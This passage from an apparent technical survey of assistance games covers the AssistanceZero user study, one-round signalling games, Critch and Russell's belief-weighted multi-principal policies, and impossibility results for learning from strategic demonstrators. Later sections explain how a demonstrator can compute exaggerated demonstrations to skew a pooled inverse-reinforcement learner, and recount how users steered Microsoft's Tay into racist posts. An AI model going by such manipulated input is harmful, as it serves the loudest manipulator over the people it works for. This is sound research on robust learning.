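| Imitation only | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

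The noisily rational player, the standard model of a demonstrator since Ramachandran and Amir, predicted people's actions least accurately and built far too fast. Imitation alone predicted them most accurately, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The piKL method, which uses tree search to steer an imitation model towards actions that earn reward, was almost as accurate as imitation alone and built at roughly human speed. Assistants trained with piKL players worked best with the other simulated players, while those trained with the two reward-maximising players did worst.

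The formal model assumes that the player's actions depend only on the blueprint and the current state of the world, so the modeled player cannot adjust her signals to what the assistant has already understood. The imitations that predicted people best had a memory of the game so far, which suggests that real players take the game's history into account.

### Sixteen people and their houses

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained the way developers usually begin training language models. This baseline first learned to predict a player's actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, then learned to copy the human assistant through supervised fine-tuning on the recorded sessions. The piKL player needed 245 actions alone. The baseline saved it 4 of them, and AssistanceZero saved it 66.

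The comparison is somewhat uneven because the baseline had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, whereas AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated player for as long as needed. It also gives little evidence of how AssistanceZero would compare with RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues left out the RLHF stage. They did so because people cannot easily judge a single Minecraft move, such as a step to the left.

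Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built one house from the test set five times, first alone for practice and then, in an order that varied between participants, alone, with the baseline, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They did not know which assistant they had. Afterwards they rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
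|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

Participants used significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test), though the paper's discussion of the study doesn't state the size of the reduction. They said the baseline was no help at all, but they were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For instance, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

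The study is small, but it gives much better evidence than earlier work did that an assistance game can produce something useful to real people. However, it leaves out much of what makes people hard to help. Every participant had an exact blueprint to follow, so nobody was unsure what they wanted or changed their mind halfway. The assistant had also practised on houses from the same collection.

### Games that one round of reasoning solves

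AssistanceZero's policy is not guaranteed to be close to optimal. Two papers from July 2026 prove guarantees for much simpler games. Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which the pragmatic-pedagogic calculation stops almost immediately.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1. The robot initially gives A a 20 per cent chance of being the shape the person wants.

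A literal robot assumes that the person acts as though she were alone. Acting alone, someone who wants A always plays the side, and someone who wants B is equally likely to play the side or the top. A block at the side therefore raises the chance of A only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and the robot completes B by playing the top. If she plays the top first, the robot plays the side and again completes B, so a person who wants A cannot get it from this robot.

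If the person wants B and anticipates the literal robot's reactions, she does best to place a block at the top, which leaves no doubt about her goal. If she wants A, she does best to place it at the side. A pragmatic robot expects this reasoning, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants A and builds A, however unlikely it initially thought A was.

Lazarski and Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if the game meets two conditions. The person's best actions for different goals must not overlap, and signalling her goal must not leave her worse off than if the robot had known it from the start. Under these conditions, the robot can infer the goal from her action, so the pair does as well as a fully informed pair, which no pair can beat. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the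 number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

These conditions are hard to meet. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so a person cannot have more goals than actions. In the Minecraft game, 20,000 actions would have to distinguish 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The office supplies game does not meet the conditions because making one of each loses 0.02 of reward when θ is 0.49.

The person's reasons for signalling can also be very weak. A literal robot that never made mistakes would build B after either action, so someone who wants A would have no reason to prefer the side. Lazarski and Fisac break the tie by having her expect the literal robot to choose noisily, and so to occasionally build A. If that robot has β = 1, playing the side is worth 0.92 more to her than playing the top. At β = 10 the difference is about 0.003, which a perfectly rational person would still act on but a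 real person might not notice.

If she doesn't signal, the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one. The chance that the pair completes the right shape is:

| | Person ignores the robot | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The figure is 60 per cent because a person who wants B and ignores the robot plays the side half the time, and the robot then builds A. Milli and Dragan warned about this mismatch. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control, since she can get either shape by choosing the right first block. That is a good reason to prefer a pragmatic robot if she will use it often enough to learn the code, but a poor one if she will use it only once.

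### Learning to cooperate with a guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a person and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round, the person sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The θs can follow any sequence that does not depend on how the two have played. Unlike the robot in the 2016 game, this assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn by trial and error which responses work.

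With ten values of θ and four actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million, possible pairs of policies. As in the method of Malik and colleagues, the search is simpler because the person knows θ. An assistant's policy lists one response to each human action, and the person picks whichever pair of action and response suits her θ. The planner therefore only has to find a good policy for the assistant.

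Menus have diminishing returns, because a new entry adds less when the existing ones already suit most of what the person might want. Suppose an owner has eight possible moods and two gestures, and the robot can answer each gesture with one of three trays. Tray A suits moods 1 to 4, tray B suits moods 5 to 8, and tray C suits moods 3 to 6. The best menu is A and B, which covers all eight moods. A greedy planner adds the tray that helps most at each step, and since each tray suits four moods, it might start with C. Adding either A or B then covers only two more moods, so the menu suits six of the eight.

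With two gestures, a greedy planner achieves 75 per cent of the best menu's value at worst. With k gestures, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu, so at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains. As k grows, this approaches 1/e, about 37 per cent, and the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. The more elaborate algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee the same fraction, 1 − 1/e, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have obtained, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which strings of human actions stand for menus, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, and the same reduction takes 100 times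 as many rounds.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". RP contains the problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", and with only a limited probability of missing a true "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The proof turns the tray problem into maximum coverage, which asks for the k sets that together contain the most elements. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e on maximum coverage is NP-hard. An assistant that learned to beat this fraction in polynomial time per round, with a shortfall that stayed small enough, would therefore solve problems that researchers believe are intractable.

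The guarantee also requires the person to run the menu-planning algorithm herself, follow the policy it gives her, and change that policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. It does not cover a person who behaves in her own way. The assistant's side is simple, with a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action.

The theorem also depends on the assumption that past play does not affect θ. If an adversary can choose each θ after seeing how the two have played, there are games with four human actions in which any pair of learners falls at least 0.3 points per round behind the best fixed pair, however long they play. Because of this assumption, the theorem does not cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what its owner wants, even if nobody means any harm. Nor does it cover a long task such as building a house, because each round is a single exchange. Ananthakrishnan and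 colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed θ to future work.

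## One machine for several people with different beliefs, 2017

The assistance games described so far have one person and one θ. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested an extension in which the robot tries to maximise the collective utility of a group, and described it as "akin to mechanism design". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules, such as those of an auction, under which people who pursue their own interests produce a good result overall.

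A year later, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) took up the narrower question of what policy a machine should follow if it already knows what each of its principals wants and believes. Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had derived the main result alone a few months earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). His examples of principals are a couple who buy a domestic robot and two nations that might build a very powerful AI system together. If the nations cannot agree on what a shared system should do, each may build its own, and a race between them would leave less time to make either system safe. Critch therefore looked for policies that would make sharing attractive to every principal.

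### A fixed weight for each person

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. In the heating example, cool gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0, medium gives them 0.4 each, and warm gives Ana 0 and Ben 0.6. All three settings are Pareto-optimal. A fourth setting that gave each of them 0.3 would not be, because both would prefer medium.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a famous theorem about such choices in 1955. In the form that Critch and Russell use, it applies to principals who share the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of

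w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the two principals' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights that are not negative and add up to 1. With more principals, the sum has more terms.

The weights come from a geometric argument. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Ana's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical one. The robot can toss a coin at the start to decide between two policies, which gives it every point on the line between them, so the available points form a shape with no dents. Through any point on the upper right edge, we can draw a straight line that keeps the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights. In the heating example, the weighted sum is 0.6w₁ for cool, 0.4 for medium and 0.6w₂ for warm, so the robot picks medium as long as neither weight exceeds two thirds.

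(The theorem needs a small correction when a weight is zero. A robot that gives Ben no weight might waste something he would have enjoyed at no cost to Ana. The "exactly when" holds under the looser definition in Critch's earlier paper, which requires only that no other policy be better for both.)

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be. A robot that serves Ana and ignores Ben can be Pareto-optimal, but Critch observes that two nations would be unlikely to agree to this. He leaves the weights to bargaining, in which each side will refuse anything worse than it could get without a deal. Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen and others rejected this inference.

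### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell's main example shows what happens when the principals disagree about the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to receive a cake, which their robot will divide. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Ana is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Ben is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

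If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Ana and Ben each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Ana when the cake is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that applies fixed weights once it has seen the cake cannot carry out the bet. The colour affects neither person's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. It cuts the cake in half if Ana's weight is between one third and two thirds, gives her all of it if her weight is higher, and gives Ben all of it if her weight is lower. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person's expected utility would still be at most 20.

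### How the weights change

The solution is to let the weights depend on what the robot observes. Before the robot has seen anything, Ana can work out her expected utility by taking each possible observation, multiplying the probability she gives it by the utility she expects if it occurs, and adding up the results. Ben can do the same with his own probabilities. The weighted sum of their expectations therefore has one part for each possible observation o:

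w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂ | o].

Here P₁ and E₁ are probabilities and averages according to Ana's beliefs, and P₂ and E₂ are those according to Ben's. The robot can choose a different action after each observation, so it maximises the sum by maximising the part for each observation separately. After observing o, it should give Ana's utility the weight w₁·P₁(o) and Ben's the weight w₂·P₂(o).

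Critch and Russell proved that the same rule holds at every later step. Let h be everything the robot has observed and done so far, and let Pⱼ(h) be the probability that principal j's beliefs gave to those observations, given the robot's actions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it always chooses an action a that maximises

w₁·P₁(h)·E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂·P₂(h)·E₂[U₂ | h, a].

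The averages assume that the robot will continue to follow the rule, so a planner calculates the policy backwards from the last step. The correction about zero weights applies here too. The robot uses Ana's beliefs to judge how well an action serves Ana, and Ben's beliefs to judge how well it serves Ben. Over time, it gives more weight to the person whose beliefs better predict its observations. If the two have the same beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

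Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red. Ana gave this a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.1, so the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Ana the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half is worth 20, and giving it all to Ben is worth 3, so Ana gets the cake. A second disagreement of the same kind would raise the ratio of their weights from 9:1 to 81:1 if Ana is right again, or make the weights equal again if Ben is right.

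The robot does not turn every disagreement into a bet. If Ana were only 60 per cent sure of red and Ben only 60 per cent sure of green, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still cut it in half. Neither would have wanted the bet, since each would have expected only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from it.

With the stronger beliefs, Ana and Ben both have good reason to sign the contract beforehand. Ana expects her weight to become 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.82. Ben also expects his weight to average 0.82. Both can sincerely expect this, although they can't both be right. Critch points out that the robot's policy is not yet Pareto-optimal as long as the robot could settle another bet that both would like. If they reject shifting weights, they turn down an arrangement that each considers better.

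Critch and Russell's proof uses the fact that the arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule. They imagine a hidden coin toss made before the robot starts. With probability w₁, the world works as Ana believes and the robot should maximise her utility; otherwise, the world works as Ben believes and the robot should maximise his. The robot never sees the coin, but it can infer from its observations which way the coin probably fell. This is an ordinary POMDP, and its optimal policies are the Pareto-optimal ones. Critch calls the coin a fiction because it links how the world is to whose wishes ought to count. In reality, Ana's good guess about the cake is no evidence that her wishes matter more than Ben's.

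### When one side has lost

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the rule on a simulated grid with two kinds of goal. One principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move failed with probability 0.2. When moves always worked, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiplied it by about 6.

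In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal's beliefs had ruled this out, so her weight fell to zero at once and no later evidence could restore it. A principal who is too sure of her beliefs can therefore lose all influence over the machine after a single surprise.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing principal expected to do from each position, by simulating the rest of the task according to her own beliefs. She wanted goal 2 and expected to do well until the robot turned, when her expectations dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that parties in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation". Critch and Russell had similarly written in 2017 that such contracts could make negotiations more successful provided the principals remained willing to uphold them after the bets were settled. Neither paper explains how to keep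 the loser willing. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which principals keep some control over the machine after they have built it.

This gap is serious because the loser of an ordinary bet loses a fixed stake, whereas Ben's lower weight carries over to later decisions that have nothing to do with cake. His weight stays low until the robot observes something he predicted better than Ana did. A referee, in a report published by NIPS (2018), also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality. The referee thought people often prefer a fair policy that is not Pareto-optimal to a Pareto-optimal one that unfairly favours someone else.

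Economists had already questioned whether this kind of agreement should count at all. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge only to add a little convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

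Ana and Ben likewise agree on the bet because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. But whatever colour the cake is, one of them gets nothing and their total utility is 30, compared with 40 if the robot had cut the cake in half.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) proposed a test that rules out such bets. They argue that tastes cannot be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They therefore count one option as better than another only if everyone prefers it and a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The cake bet fails this test because Ana prefers it to half a cake only if she thinks the probability of red is above two thirds, and Ben only if he thinks it is below one third.

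Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) instead weaken the Pareto condition so that society's utility function is a weighted combination of the individuals' utilities and its belief is a weighted combination of their beliefs. With equal weights, a robot built this way would give red a probability of 0.5 and cut the cake in half.

Mongin describes a theorem showing that, when people differ in both beliefs and utilities, an observer (here, the machine) cannot in general respect all their unanimous preferences and also have a single belief and a single utility function, unless it adopts one person's belief or utility as its own. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respect only some of those preferences, while Critch and Russell respect all of them and give up the single belief. In Critch and Russell's example, an imaginary coin makes the value of the same slice of cake depend on a hidden fact. The standard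 theory behind the theorem excludes this kind of dependence.

Which choice is better depends on what the machine is for. If two nations would otherwise build rival systems, their beliefs when they sign are what matter, and the bet may be necessary to get both to sign. The case for the bet is weaker with a household robot, since Ana and Ben have to go on living together after one of them has lost. Some difficulties would remain even if everyone shared the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a December 2025 paper on people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes even when everyone holds the same range.

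### What the machine must already know

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which excludes many ordinary disagreements. If Ana is confident only because she saw the baker mixing red icing, Ben should change his mind when he learns this. Critch suggests that people with private information might trade it for influence, so Ben could accept a lower weight in return for hearing what Ana saw. But he gives no procedure for such a trade.

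More importantly for assistance games, the theorem takes both principals' utilities and beliefs as given. One NIPS referee objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the machine calculates its policy from models it has at the start and does not learn from rewards. Another said it was impractical to assume that the machine knows people's beliefs, because people may be unwilling or unable to state them precisely enough. Critch had listed both problems himself. He wrote that a full account would have to include the teaching behaviour found in the 2016 game, that the machine should probably learn people's beliefs as well as their utilities, and that the learning method should not reward people for misrepresenting either.

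Learning people's beliefs and utilities from demonstrations is harder than learning utilities alone. If Ben turns up the heating before bed, he may like a warm room, or he may like the same temperature as Ana but expect a colder night than she does. A robot that mistook one for the other would use the wrong utility for Ben, and would also shift the weights between him and Ana incorrectly when the night turned out to be mild.

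## Strategic demonstrators and an impossibility result, 2020

Critch wrote in 2017 that a machine serving several people should learn what they want by a method that doesn't reward them for misrepresenting it. In 2020, a Berkeley group that included Critch, Russell and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. They found that, under fairly general conditions, every acceptable method sometimes rewards a person for demonstrating something other than what she wants.

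The result appeared in two short workshop papers with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues introduced the model in July 2020, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues revised it that December.

### What changes with a second person

A multi-principal assistance game (MPAG) is an assistance game in which one robot acts for N people, whose reward functions may differ widely. Fickinger and colleagues were thinking of systems that affect many people at once, such as recommendation algorithms, self-driving cars and parole algorithms. The robot tries to maximise a social welfare function of everyone's rewards, while each person tries to maximise only her own.

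In the 2016 game, the person and the robot have the same payoff, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. With two people, the game is no longer fully cooperative. In the heating example, a robot that knows Ana's and Ben's utilities and maximises their sum chooses medium, which gives each of them 0.4. If Ben can convince the robot that warm is worth 1 to him and the other settings are worth 0, the totals become 0.6 for cool, 0.4 for medium and 1 for warm. The robot then chooses warm, so Ben gets 0.6 and Ana gets 0. Requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1 doesn't prevent this, because Ben's false utilities also add up to 1.

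Both papers concentrate on a special case called multi-principal apprenticeship learning. The world is an MDP without a reward function, and each person has a private reward function of her own. Each person first demonstrates one or more trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The robot sees all the demonstrations and then acts alone. Its aim is to produce the trajectory τ that maximises

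W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ)),

where Rᵢ(τ) is the total reward of person i and W is the welfare function. W could be the minimum, but Fickinger and colleagues mainly use the sum.

A mechanism is a procedure, possibly randomized, that turns the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. For example, one mechanism runs IRL on each person's demonstrations separately, combines the inferred rewards with W, and plans for the combined reward. Another pools all the demonstrations and infers a single reward.

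Each person earns reward twice, once while she demonstrates and again when the robot acts. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues write her utility as

U = α·V(her demonstration) + (1 − α)·V(the robot's policy),

where V is the value according to her own reward function. The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations she gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. Someone who spends one evening showing the robot how to heat the house and then lives with the results for years has an α close to zero. The second term depends on what everybody else demonstrates, so the demonstrators are playing a game with one another even if they never meet.

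### A demonstration as a ballot

If the world has only one state, a demonstration is just a choice among the available actions. The demonstration then works like a vote, and the robot's later behaviour is like the result of the election.

Suppose a third person, Cleo, moves in with Ana and Ben. Each of them sets the heating once, and from then on the robot uses the most popular setting, choosing at random if there is a tie. Medium is worth 0.5 to Cleo, cool 0.4 and warm 0.1. Suppose Ana demonstrates cool and Ben demonstrates warm. If Cleo honestly demonstrates medium, she creates a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she demonstrates cool instead, cool wins and she gets 0.4. But her best demonstration depends on what the others do. If Ana had demonstrated medium, Cleo would have done best to demonstrate medium too.

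A mechanism is straightforward if every person, whatever her preferences, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. Under a straightforward mechanism, Cleo would not need to guess what Ana and Ben would demonstrate, and the robot would not need to work out what Cleo had guessed.

Longer demonstrations are also ballots, but there are more of them to choose from. With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, a person can demonstrate 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, different sequences of moves. The theory holds for any finite number of sequences, so Fickinger and colleagues could apply two theorems about voting by the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

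The earlier theorem, from 1973, concerns procedures that leave nothing to chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates it for ranked ballots and notes that Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Every such procedure has at least one of three properties:

- Some voter can gain by misrepresenting her preferences.
- One voter is a dictator, who always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes.
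- There are no more than two possible outcomes.

The plurality vote on the heating has three possible outcomes and no dictator, so there had to be a situation like Cleo's.

A robot can also choose at random, which might seem to offer a way out. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, closed off most of it. He proved that every straightforward procedure is equivalent to drawing lots among procedures of two kinds. A duple procedure limits the outcome to a fixed pair of options. A unilateral procedure lets only one person influence the outcome. This version of the theorem covers any finite set of strategies, so it applies to trajectories as well as to ranked ballots. (It has a technical condition, which Fickinger and colleagues express by limiting it to "versatile" trajectories. A trajectory is versatile if it is the best strategy for a whole range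 of utilities and not only for one exact combination.)

### What an honest lottery costs

Gibbard's 1977 paper gives examples of procedures that nobody can manipulate. One is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. A voter who misrepresents her preferences in that vote can only help the option she likes less.

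Both procedures serve Ana and Ben badly compared with medium, which would give them a total utility of 0.8. If the robot draws one of their ballots, it chooses cool or warm with equal probability, and the total is 0.6. If it draws two settings and tosses a coin when Ana and Ben disagree about them, the total is about 0.67 on average. A robot limited to a fixed pair could do even worse, since the pair might leave out medium or, on a larger task, every sensible plan.

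Gibbard called such lotteries "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. He also showed that, when there are at least three options, adding one modest requirement leaves only procedures that pick a dictator at random. The requirement is that the procedure never adopt an option that everyone ranks below some other option.

Even that lottery fails the weaker kind of Pareto test that Critch used. Drawing a ballot from the hat gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.3 each, while medium would give each of them 0.4 for certain. Gibbard proved that a procedure based on rankings of three or more options can be immune to manipulation and avoid such lotteries only if it always obeys the same person. So a robot that learns from rankings cannot be both immune to manipulation and Pareto optimal in the way Critch and Russell wanted unless it ignores all but one principal.

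Gibbard counts a procedure as manipulable if one person could gain by misrepresenting her preferences in at least one logically possible situation, so the theorem does not imply that people will often mislead the robot, or gain much when they do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which studies the people who supply preference data for language models, therefore also defines a weaker standard that allows a limited incentive to misreport.

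### Ways around the theorem

The theorem has two main conditions. First, any pattern of preferences must be possible. Second, the demonstrations must have little value of their own, because Gibbard's voters care only about the outcome of the vote. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues state the deterministic theorem for a sufficiently small α. In both papers, they propose dropping the second condition by ensuring that people lose something when they demonstrate dishonestly. They considered and rejected three other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

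One way around the impossibility result is to allow only single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on a line and each person has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose Ana wants no heating, Cleo wants 2 hours a day and Ben wants 6. If the robot uses the median of their demonstrations, it heats the house for 2 hours. Ben gains nothing by demonstrating 12 hours, because the median is still 2. But Fickinger and colleagues point out that rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. For example, a person might be happy to sleep with the window open and the heating off, or with the window shut and the heating on, but dislike everything in between. In other tasks, such as choosing a robot's path through a building, the options do not lie on a line.

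Another way out is to charge each person for the loss that her influence on the decision causes the others, as in some mechanisms designed by economists. If the utilities in the heating example are sums of money, then without Ben the robot would choose cool and Ana would get 0.6. Ben's honest demonstration changes the choice to medium, which costs Ana 0.2, so he pays 0.2. Medium is worth 0.4 to him, so he is left with 0.2. If he pretends to care only about warm, the robot chooses warm and Ana loses 0.6. Ben then pays 0.6 for a setting worth 0.6 to him and is left with nothing.

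Fickinger and colleagues set this solution aside because their model has no payments between the AI system and its users. This is a modeling choice, and some real systems could charge people. Payments also require everyone's utility to be measurable in money, which is a strong assumption when some people are much richer than others.

The third hope is that cheating is possible in theory but working out how to do it takes too much computation. A voter in an ordinary election may be able to consider every possible ballot, but a demonstrator can't consider 10²⁴ demonstrations one by one. However, Fickinger and colleagues found an efficient way to plan a misleading demonstration against a common type of algorithm.

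### Why pooling invites exaggeration

The mechanism they attacked pools everyone's demonstrations and runs maximum entropy IRL on them, as Ziebart and colleagues had done with their taxi drivers. It treats all the trajectories as the work of one noisily rational person and finds the reward parameter θ for which the predicted feature totals equal the average of φ(τ₁), …, φ(τ_N), the totals along the demonstrated trajectories:

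E[φ(τ) | θ] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

Anyone who can change the average can therefore change what the robot does. Suppose the only feature is hours of heating per day. Ana demonstrates 0 and Ben wants 6. If Ben demonstrates 6, the average is 3, and a robot that matches it heats the house for 3 hours. If he demonstrates 12, the average is 6, and the robot heats the house for the 6 hours he wants.

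Ana can exaggerate too. Suppose she wants 2 hours, and the robot would heat for 4 if both she and Ben demonstrated honestly. If Ben demonstrates 10 hours to raise the average to 6, Ana can leave the heating off to bring it down to 5. Ben can then demonstrate 12 hours, which raises the average back to 6, and Ana can't respond because she can't go below zero. Averaging favours whoever has more room to exaggerate, regardless of whose wishes are stronger.

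Each person has less influence on the average in a larger group. With nine people who demonstrate 0, Ben would have to demonstrate 60 hours of heating a day to raise the average to 6. Even if he ran the heating for all 24 hours, the average would only be 2.4. But the group's size doesn't limit his influence if he can submit as many demonstrations as he likes.

With many features, Ben's calculation is the same, except that he chooses a whole list of totals. Let μ(θᵢ) be the average feature totals of the policy that is best for person i. To make the overall average equal to μ(θᵢ), she needs a demonstration with totals of N·μ(θᵢ) minus the sum of everyone else's totals. The map may not allow such a path, so she looks for the one that comes closest, by minimising

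‖φ(τᵢ) − (N·μ(θᵢ) − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τⱼ))‖².

In the heating example, the target is 2 × 6 − 0 = 12.

This is almost the same calculation that produced instructive demonstrations in 2016. In that work, the person sought a path whose features were close to μ(θ), so that the robot would infer her true preferences. The formula above reduces to that when N = 1. With a second person, her target becomes 2μ(θᵢ) − φ(τⱼ), which misleads the robot about her preferences by overstating every difference between the two people.

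To find the path efficiently, Fickinger and colleagues describe behaviour by the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each time step. On a grid of 30 cells with four moves and 40 steps, this takes 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 numbers instead of 10²⁴ sequences. The feature totals are weighted sums of these probabilities. The rules of movement are also linear, since the probability of being in a cell at one step must equal the total probability of arriving there from the step before. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a standard problem, solvable in polynomial time.

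The December paper describes the result as computing a person's best response, which is a little too strong. When no path reaches the target exactly, the path with the closest features may not lead to the most reward, because the person may care about some features much more than others. The solution also consists of probabilities, so a single path drawn from it matches the intended totals only on average. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues had more cautiously called their solver a heuristic that finds an approximate best response.

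Even an approximate solver weakens any protection that comes from the difficulty of cheating, because a demonstrator can benefit from an imperfect lie. But she needs to know which algorithm the robot uses and what the others have demonstrated or are likely to demonstrate. She is more likely to know this if she is one of two people sharing a house than if she is one of a million users.

### Two partners on a grid

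The July paper tried the solver on a simulated 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. The robot pooled one trajectory from each of two demonstrators, inferred a single reward by maximum entropy IRL and followed the best policy for it. The second demonstrator always had the weights (0.9, 1, 0), so she valued the first two features about equally and did not care about the third. Her aim combined the reward from her own demonstration with the effect on the robot, as in the formula for U.

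| First demonstrator's weights | Second demonstrator's best demonstration |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | The path that is best for her own reward |
| (0, 0, 1) | A different path |

This is probably because the first partner pulls the robot towards a feature she also values, while the other pulls it towards one that is worthless to her. She therefore has more to gain from distorting her demonstration when her partner's wishes conflict with hers.

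Fickinger and colleagues offered this as evidence that the mechanism isn't straightforward, since the same person should demonstrate different things to the same robot depending on who else is teaching it. The test supports that, but it covers only one small map and two partners, all with simulated people. The paper shows the paths and the inferred rewards, but not how much reward the strategic demonstrator gained.

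In the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested the solver on a grid again and reported that it found the misleading path very quickly. As before, the path depended on what the others had demonstrated and was not the one the person would have chosen if she were alone.

Pooling can work in some cases. Fickinger and colleagues cite work by Noothigattu and others showing that feature matching finds a good policy when the demonstrators' rewards are random variations on one underlying reward. That result assumes honest demonstrators, but people who want nearly the same things have little reason to be dishonest.

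### A chatbot and its pranksters

The December paper also gives a real example. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it promoted as getting smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day, users got Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Fickinger and colleagues find three problems in this episode:

- The inputs were easy to manipulate, because people talking to Tay knew that it was a system they could steer. Records of ordinary conversations would not have had this fault.
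- Tay's creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment.
- The users disagreed among themselves. Some wanted offensive jokes, and they influenced Tay by sending extremely racist messages and by sending a great many of them.

Their theory mainly concerns the manipulable inputs and the extreme messages. They liken a prankster, who sends a far more racist message than anyone would normally write, to a demonstrator who exaggerates to move a compromise towards what he wants, as Ben does when he runs the heating for 12 hours.

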